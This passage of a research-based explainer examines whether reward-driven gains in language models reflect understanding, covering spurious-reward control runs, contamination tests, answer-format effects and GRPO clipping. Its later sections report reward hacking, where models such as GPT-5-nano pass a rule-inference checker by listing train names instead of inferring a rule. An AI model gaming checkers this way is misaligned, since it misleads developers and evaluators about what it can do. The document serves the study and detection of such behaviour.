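# Testing whether reward-driven gains in language models reflect understanding

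## Why a higher score after training can mean several things

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further for particular kinds of work. For mathematics, logic, science and code, this further training now usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and the training reinforces whatever produced the correct ones. Models trained this way score higher on benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. A model may score higher because it has a better way of solving problems, but it may also recall answers from its training data, put its answers in the format the checking program accepts, or exploit a gap in the check. The benchmark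 score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How outcome-rewarded training works

An *outcome reward* is a training signal that depends only on whether the model's final answer passes a check. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods for AI agents, lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards, since nobody has to grade the intermediate steps. When a program does the checking, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

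One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem, say a word problem whose answer is 36.
2. It writes several solutions, perhaps eight, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that they differ.
3. A checker pulls the final answer out of each solution and compares it with the answer key. For code, it runs the program against a set of tests.
4. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
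5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 used, the strength of the push on solution $i$ out of $G$ is its "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the solution's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ solutions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round.

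The formula has no separate term for the *reasoning trace*, the text that the model writes before its final answer. Suppose one of the two right solutions derives 36 correctly, while the other drops a term but still reaches 36 because a second mistake cancels the first. Both get +1.73, so the update makes all their tokens more likely, including the mistakes. A careful derivation with a copying error in its last line gets −0.58, the same as gibberish would. *ContextRL* (2026) reports a real case in which a model picked the right option in a question about two pairs of magnets after describing one pair as attracting when the picture showed it repelling. A check on the answer alone would have rewarded this response.

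*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) examined the same problem using solutions that human raters and checking programs had sorted by whether the answer was right and whether the steps were valid. Lucky guesses earned rewards comparable to those of good solutions, and solutions with valid steps but a wrong answer earned about as little as those with invalid steps and a wrong answer. This is inevitable with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. More surprisingly, the rewards still followed final correctness much more closely than the validity of the steps even though the comparison included two process reward models, which are designed to grade individual steps.

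Training strengthens a habit in proportion to how often it leads to an accepted answer. A sound derivation succeeds far more often than guessing, which works a quarter of the time on a four-option question, so over thousands of problems training should still favour the derivation. This argument is weaker when an unsound method succeeds about as often as a sound one, for instance because the training problems all follow one pattern or because the checker accepts some wrong answers. It is also weaker when the model almost never produces a sound derivation, so that guesses earn most of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

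### A working sense of understanding

In the limited, working sense used here, a model understands a kind of problem if it has a procedure that gives right answers for valid reasons and keeps working when irrelevant features of the problem change. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that show why a test score is not enough to judge this. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test inputs right. EQUATION computes $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. Equating understanding with test performance would mean ranking LOOK-UP higher, but EQUATION understands the problem better in the working sense because its answers follow from the relation between time and distance, and it can handle times that are not in any table.

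The working sense of understanding is less demanding than some philosophical accounts. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, has stable links to that target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Tests on altered problems check for behaviour that such a model would explain and a lookup table would not, rather than for the model itself. This is close to the philosopher James Woodward's idea, reported by Chen and colleagues, that grasping something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

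Researchers have long disputed whether behaviour can establish understanding, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided. In his Chinese Room argument (1980), John Searle imagined a person who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book but understands none of them. Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), however, consider it premature to dismiss understanding in language models. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, they argue that a simple training objective can produce complicated internal processing, and that failure on some tasks does not prove a capacity absent, since capacities come in degrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) objects more narrowly that tests of behaviour cannot identify which internal mechanism produced a score. Researchers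 can make progress without settling these disputes by asking about *construct validity*, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. On that view, behaviour is evidence whose strength depends on the test, and no test has to be conclusive.

Much of the current evidence is weak by this standard. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also examined GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, in detail. They judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but thought that contamination (test problems or their answers turning up in training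 data) had probably helped raise scores over the years. They also wanted more clarity wherever people interpret the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. So a score that is decent evidence of ability in grade-school mathematics can still be poor evidence of logical reasoning.

### Five explanations of a gain

A rise in score after outcome-rewarded training has at least five possible sources, and a single training run can combine them. The model may have learned a better procedure that solves problems it had no way of solving before. Researchers can test for this with small edits that make the old method fail, or with harder, combined or unfamiliar problems. Or the model may apply a procedure it already had more reliably. Repeated sampling can provide evidence of this. If the model before training (the *starting model*) already reaches the answer in one of several attempts, it already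 had a way to reach it.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, drawing eight answers per problem in physics and mathematics. It split every change in score into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means giving an answer within the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach counts the problems one model solved when the other finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, with the starting model's count subtracted from the trained model's. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five (3.5%) still counted as such after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

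Yang also looked for the decisive step that separated right solutions from wrong ones, using 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared a right and a wrong solution to each problem, without knowing which model had written which, and identified the decisive step. A second reader then looked for that step in the starting model's other attempts, and found it in all 26 cases where a decisive step had been identified. Often the starting model had written the step even in its wrong solutions but had not followed through on it.

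That is fairly strong evidence for "more reliable use" in the models examined. But it comes from a preprint by a single researcher, and 18 of the 20 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. All the starting models could also already write long reasoning traces, which leaves less for the reward to add. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites contrary work on ProRL, a long-running training recipe whose developers report solutions that sampling from the starting model does not reach. When Yang measured ProRL v2 on physics at its own training limit, the model gained by finishing more answers and was slightly more reliable on a stricter measure.

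The remaining three explanations describe a *proxy gain*, a rise in score that does not come from a better ability to solve the kind of problem the score stands for. One is recall. If the test problems were in the training data, the model may retrieve their answers, and an outcome reward is the same whether an answer is retrieved or derived. Contamination probes can help test for this, as can rewording a problem or changing its numbers, which makes the stored answer less useful or useless.

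A score can also rise because the model has learned the expected answer format. Before training, a model may solve a problem and still score zero because the checker cannot find its answer or fails to match "0.5" with "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that changing only the method of extracting the answer can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. A little training on where and how to write the answer could therefore look like a gain in mathematics. Control runs test for this by rewarding the format alone or by giving a spurious reward, one unrelated to correctness.

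Lastly, the model may have learned a shortcut that satisfies the checker without doing the task. In one benchmark that Gupta and Joshi review, the task was to infer a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed labels instead of inferring a rule. In another experiment, the checker was deliberately set up to wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The model learned to produce the word, so the share of arithmetic problems it solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Auditing the reasoning trace can catch such shortcuts, as can testing whether the answer depends on the trace. Testing the model in another domain also helps if no similar shortcut works there.

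### The same test before and after training

To test any of these explanations, researchers give the starting model and the trained model the same test under the same conditions and measure the change. Keeping the conditions the same is harder than it sounds. Tu and colleagues re-ran published models with one checker, one family of prompts and matched sampling, and averaged 32 single attempts per problem. The developers of Open-RS3-1.5B had reported 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%. Most differences were smaller, and some re-run scores were higher than the reported ones. The differences show how much the set-up matters, but the re-run scores are not corrections, because the reported scores also used different scoring rules. On AIME, the random seed and the sampling settings alone move a score by 3 to 5 points. The competition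 has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The score gap between trained and starting models can also depend on the token limit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens. Comparing the models only at the short limit would have made a difference in response length look like a difference in ability.

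A higher score can also reflect a greater willingness to answer. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 items unanswered, while a reinforcement-trained model of the same family and size left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% and 17.1% respectively. A related model trained only to imitate worked solutions left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning is not needed to explain the drop. The starting model in a comparison therefore has to be the immediate predecessor, not an earlier relative.

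An example with invented figures shows what the comparison adds when the test uses *variants*, altered versions of benchmark problems.

| Illustrative scores (%) | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Variants | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| Gap | 10 | 13 | +3 |

A gap between the finished model's scores on the originals and the variants does not show that training caused the model to memorise answers, because the gap may have existed before training. Here the finished model scores 75 on the originals and 62 on the variants, but 10 points of that 13-point gap were there before training began. Training added 25 points on the originals, and 22 of those carried over to the variants.

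Even the 3-point widening needs careful interpretation, because the gap grew in points but shrank in relative terms. The score on the variants rose from 80% of the score on the original problems to about 83%. With 500 problems in each cell, and the four scores treated as independent, the standard error of the widening is about 4 points, which is larger than the widening itself, though pairing each variant with its original would normally reduce it. The 22-point gain that carried over to the variants is evidence against recall of the original answers as the main source of the gain, but it does not yet show that the model learned a better procedure. A variant usually asks for its answer in the same form as the original, so a gain in answer format would carry over too.

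## Training with uninformative rewards, contamination and answer format

Researchers can separate a gain in answer format from a gain in mathematics by altering the training, but not by altering the test problems. In a *control run*, they train the same starting model again with the same settings, but replace the correct reward with one that carries little or no information about which answers are right. If the score still rises, that rise did not depend on learning which answers are right.

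### One model under five rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO under five rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the answer key | +29.1 |
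| Majority vote | The answer matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong | The answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | The response contains something inside a "boxed" command, the usual way of marking a final answer | +13.8 |

Rewarding responses at random therefore produced about three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The revised version of February 2026, which develops Shao and colleagues' explanation further, gives the same two figures. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is a little easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured largely sound reasoning. They also suggest that the format mattered, because a response could earn the reward only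 by stating an answer that the checker could find.

Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only under the correct reward. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from informative rewards, but its score stayed flat or fell under spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also re-ran two published training methods, one that learns from the model's own majority votes and one that uses a single training example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for the others, so testing only on Qwen would have made them appear to work in general. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, recommends testing several model families and routinely including spurious-reward baselines as controls.

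Random rewards eventually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions that contained Python code from 65% to 95.6%, although the model had no way to run the code. Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning. Before training, for example, when the model was asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, then wrote the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and turned that into the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. At that stage, it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain from training came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

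This correlation could merely reflect which problems the model happens to answer with code, so Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. When only responses without Python could earn the format reward, the gain from that reward disappeared. With the same restriction, however, the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another habit that training can bring out.

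The 7.7-point difference between the gains under the correct reward (29.1 points) and the random reward (21.4 points) may understate what the model learned from the correct reward. Under the correct reward, the use of code reasoning rose at first and then declined as the model became more accurate in plain language. This did not happen under the random reward, so the two runs reached their scores partly in different ways. A control run shows how large a gain is possible without information about correctness, but it cannot show that the correctly rewarded model made its gain in the same way.

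### How a coin toss can push in one direction

A high share of correct answers among those rewarded does not explain why random rewards work, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the updates cancel on average. Tolerance of noise does not explain it either. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards, but learning stopped at 50%, where the reward no longer carries any information.

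In the revised version, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the model from the version that wrote the solutions. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under that earlier version. Leaving out a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, the algorithm maximises the average of

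$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Once $\rho$ has risen above the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below the lower limit the reverse holds, and only upward pushes remain. Under random rewards, then, clipping tends to pull a token back whenever its probability has strayed too far.

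This pull is uneven for tokens that were already likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with $\delta = 0.2$. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the downward correction never applies, but the upward correction applies whenever the probability falls below $0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either limit but mostly stays between them, so the corrections don't consistently push it in one direction. Over many updates, the model's likely choices become even more likely. For example, a model that usually begins a Python program at some point in a solution will do so more often.

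Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping, either in the code or by making only one update per batch of solutions, which leaves nothing to clip. Over 650 training steps, these runs did not reproduce the rise in code reasoning and accuracy. That supports the explanation, but runs without clipping also varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias does not account for the gains, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output, meaning how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens.

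Even if clipping is the mechanism, it explains only how a random reward can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If the model's training data included the benchmark, those tendencies may include reproducing memorized solutions.

### Can the model finish the question?

Wu and colleagues tested for recall by giving a model the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether it could write the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers $n$ above 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, including $2^{24}$, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

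| First 60% of the problem given | Rest reproduced exactly (%): Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rest reproduced exactly (%): Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nobody can deduce $2^{24}$ from the opening of that question, so the MATH-500 result is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data. The zeros on the newer sets strengthen that evidence, because a model that was just good at guessing how mathematics problems end should have guessed some of those endings too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar.

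Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen may have reconstructed the questions and then solved them instead of recalling the answers, and many of the responses that Wu and colleagues inspected contained coherent reasoning. Failure on the test also doesn't show that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because a model may have trained on a reworded or translated copy, which would help it answer the problems without enabling it to reproduce their original wording.

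### Training on problems that nobody has seen

If random rewards work by helping the model recall solutions, they should fail on problems that cannot have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested this with *RandomCalculation*, a set of program-generated arithmetic expressions built from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and validated it on 300, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones.

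The answers often run to many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost never pay out. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward as the correct one:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right answer and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the right answer is 100 and the model gives 100.2, it loses 0.1 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, leaving a reward of 0.899.

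With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random and wrong-answer rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations went from five steps to ten. Rewarding incorrect answers and withholding the reward for correct ones made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than the model's strength in mathematics, explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500.

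The experiment shows that a correct reward can produce a gain that recall of test problems cannot explain, but the paper's conclusion about MATH-500 goes further than the evidence. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in that it has no word problems, demands long decimals, and uses a graded reward. Habits that help with competition problems, such as setting up a formula in Python, may help less with a ten-step calculation that the model has to carry out itself, digit by digit. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500.

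### A search for recall inside the model

The recall explanation also leaves unclear why a model that had already stored the solutions started at only 49.4%, and how a meaningless reward could bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. During training with wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo both measures rose, and on LiveMathBench both stayed high.

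Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the spuriously trained model into the starting model, layer by layer, and checked whether this restored the right answers. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often treat as a store of facts, restored more answers than copying the attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They interpret this to mean that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could strengthen or suppress the performance they attribute to contamination by scaling particular neurons in this part of the network up or down. Llama showed no comparable pattern of recovery.

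These interventions are better evidence about mechanism than scores alone, but their weak point is the choice of problems. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model newly solved by switching to Python or putting its answer in a box would also count as leaked, so the layers they found may drive a mixture of recall and other habits. They accept that recall does not explain everything, since the score on the apparently clean LiveMathBench also rose slightly. The same questions improved there whether the reward was correct, wrong or random, and they take this as a sign of better formatting and abilities the model already had.

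### Model strength, and random rewards as a probe

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that whether a model benefits from random rewards depends on how strong it is before this training. A stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions, so a random reward reinforces fewer of them and does less damage.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough. The researchers took two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding a more selective mixture of high-quality data. They trained both on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong solutions rewarded by accident was the same. They repeated the training 16 times for each combination and tested the models on newly generated word problems in the style of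 GSM8K.

| Source of the solutions | Model trained | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of solutions, so the gain depends on something about the model being trained as well as the quality of the solutions it writes. Because the test problems were synthetic, recall of published answers cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards.

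The score of 80.0% needs careful interpretation because most of the total gain came from one run. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those. The other fifteen gained an average of about 0.4 points each. The gains were less concentrated in one run with the later checkpoint's own solutions.

Mao and colleagues also trained an even later checkpoint on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no evaluation rose above 23%. A model can't learn to solve word problems from random tokens, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The instruction also specified where to put the answer,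 so some of the gain could be from better formatting.

Mao and colleagues want to put this effect to use. They define a model's *reachability* as the best average performance that training can bring it to under fixed constraints:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big]$$

In this formula, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{A}$ is any permitted training procedure, $B$ is the training budget, $U$ is the randomness in training, and $J$ is the score on the task. A random reward cannot teach the model which answers are right, so training with one probes abilities that the model has but does not yet use. Early OLMo-2 checkpoints barely improved under any reward, later ones improved under correct rewards, and those from the final stage sometimes also improved a great deal under random rewards.

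The idea could help separate existing ability from new learning, because checkpoints with the same score can improve by very different amounts in training. Two that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. But the formula averages over the randomness in training, while the most striking results come from the best of many runs. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, even when the training rewards don't.

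Clipping, recall and model strength can be compatible explanations. Clipping would explain how an uninformative reward can push a model in a consistent direction, and recall, code reasoning and formatting are things it could push the model towards. A stronger starting model has more such abilities to bring out. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, there is good evidence for contamination and for the effect of code reasoning, but nobody has established how much each contributed to the 21.4-point gain. All these control runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how much a much larger model trained in 2026 would gain from random rewards.

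### How much of a gain is answer format

Part of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, nearly as much as the random reward did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's message, sharply lowered the scores of the base models, which had never trained on dialogue in that format. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as high as the trained versions eventually did.

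This suggests measuring gains from the starting model's score with its best prompt, a check that needs no extra training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official or standardised evaluations. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples in the prompt do.

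Researchers can also split a finished gain into its parts. In 2026 the Indian company Gnani.AI released a model with about 32 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for any one token. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report that reinforcement learning raised its score on 5,000 MATH problems from 51.0% to 85.8%. The grader looked for a boxed answer, which the model often failed to give before training. Its score can be written as

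$$S = pc + (1-p)u$$

where $p$ is the share of responses with a boxed answer, $c$ is the accuracy of those responses and $u$ is the accuracy of the rest. Training raised $p$ from 58.2% to 92.2%, but $c$ only from 86.4% to 92.2%. Before training, $u$ was below 2%. Changing $p$ alone, with both accuracies held at their starting values, adds nearly 29 of the 34.8 points, or 83% of the gain. With the accuracies held at their final values, the share is 81%.

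Raj and colleagues' main figure, 94%, comes from removing the reasoning trace before looking for a boxed answer, as the grader does. This excludes 150 boxed answers from before training, all incorrect, so $c$ starts higher and has less room to rise. Including the trace changes the figure by more than ten points, but boxing accounts for most of the gain either way.

An equation like this does not show why the boxes were missing. The model may have solved those problems and failed to mark the answer, or it may have got stuck, in which case a rise in $p$ would include problems it had newly learned to finish. Asking the starting model for a boxed answer after each unboxed solution would help distinguish the two. Results on the AIME favour the first possibility. On the 2025 competition the model scored 72.9% before reinforcement learning and 74.4% after it. A model that can solve nearly three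 quarters of the AIME should solve far more than half of MATH, most of which is easier, so its low MATH score was probably a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Format can also lower a score, which complicates tests of transfer to other domains. This model scored lower on questions in Indian languages because it began to answer them in English.

### Exams newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised an exam written after its training data were collected. Using such an exam rules out memorisation more reliably than checking a benchmark against the developers' list of training sources, since such lists can be incomplete and text is copied between web pages. The exam must be newer than the data used in every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, and some of that data can be more recent than the starting model's release. The same exam may not work for later models.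 AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but the training data of a model built in 2026 may well include it.

In the control runs by Shao and colleagues, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which came after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and all the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this pattern if recall had contributed to the AIME 2024 gains. But it is weak evidence on its own, because 4.5 points is little more than one problem and the two exams may differ in how well they suit the model's habits.

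Testing a model on an exam newer than its training data rules out exact copies of the problems, but competition problems often resemble older ones, and a model can adapt a solution it has seen to a near-duplicate. The partial-problem test gives a rough measure of how predictable such problems are. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 5 of the 30, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3, although neither can have seen them. Instead of waiting for the next competition, evaluators can change the numbers in older problems, as the VAR-MATH benchmark does.

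A new exam also doesn't rule out gains from better formatting, finishing more answers, or using a familiar method more reliably, because these help just as much on new problems as on old ones. A new exam is therefore most informative when the control models are tested on it too. If the correctly rewarded model outscores the randomly rewarded one by more than the variation between repeated training runs, the difference is unlikely to come from recalled answers or from habits that random rewards can bring out.

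## Rewording and renaming the problem

Outsiders can't do control runs on a commercial model, because these require retraining it, but they can change the test problems. An *invariance test* changes the wording, names, layout or irrelevant details of a problem while keeping the task the same, and checks whether the model still succeeds. If a model can work out when two trains meet, it should do so whether the towns are called Leeds and York or A and B.

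We learn more when a model fails such a test than when it passes. A model that succeeds only with certain names is using something other than the relation the problem describes. But a model can pass by recalling the original answer, which is still correct. Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the MATH-500 question about $2^{24}$ well enough to complete it, so it could probably answer a reworded version from memory. This is one reason benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic also change the numbers.

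Failures also need to be compared with chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will often succeed on one wording and fail on another, even if the wording doesn't affect its success rate.

### A rule and a list of trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoid the problem of chance by asking the model only once. Their method, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, checks that one answer on two versions of the problem, which is possible because the answer is a small program. The tasks come from SLR-Bench, the rule-inference benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's review. Each task describes some trains, their cars and whether each train goes east or west, and the model must find a rule that explains the directions.

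In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

which means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. A model can also write

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

which only repeats what the task already stated. The usual check runs the answer on the original trains and accepts it if every eastbound train comes out as eastbound and no westbound train does. Both answers pass.

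The additional check renames every object, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but leaves the colours and other attributes unchanged. It then reruns the same answer. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it does not include t1. Helff and colleagues define a *shortcut* as an answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

An answer that mentions no particular train or car must give the same result after the renaming, so the method never flags a genuine rule by mistake. However, it can miss shortcuts. For example, a model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still be a list of trains, but it would pass both checks, so the shortcut counts below are minimums.

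Some of the shortcuts were plain lists. On one task, GPT-5-mini declared train0 to train9 eastbound. GPT-5's answer looked more like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut, but that seems a lot to infer from this example. The task asks for a rule, so GPT-5 may have written its list as one to follow the instructions.

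### Which models wrote lists

SLR-Bench has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives shortcuts as a share of the hardest tasks that the model failed to solve with a genuine rule, which allows a fairer comparison between models of different ability.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250 tasks: solved (%) | Hardest 250 tasks: shortcuts | Shortcuts per 100 unsolved |
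|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 44 | 59 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3 | 184 | 76 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues report in their text that GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. (Their table adds up to 83 for high effort.) They also report that 458 of the 498 total shortcuts came from the harder half of the levels. GPT-5-nano wrote 368 of the 498, so this result mostly reflects one model, but GPT-5-mini's shortcuts also came mostly from the harder levels.

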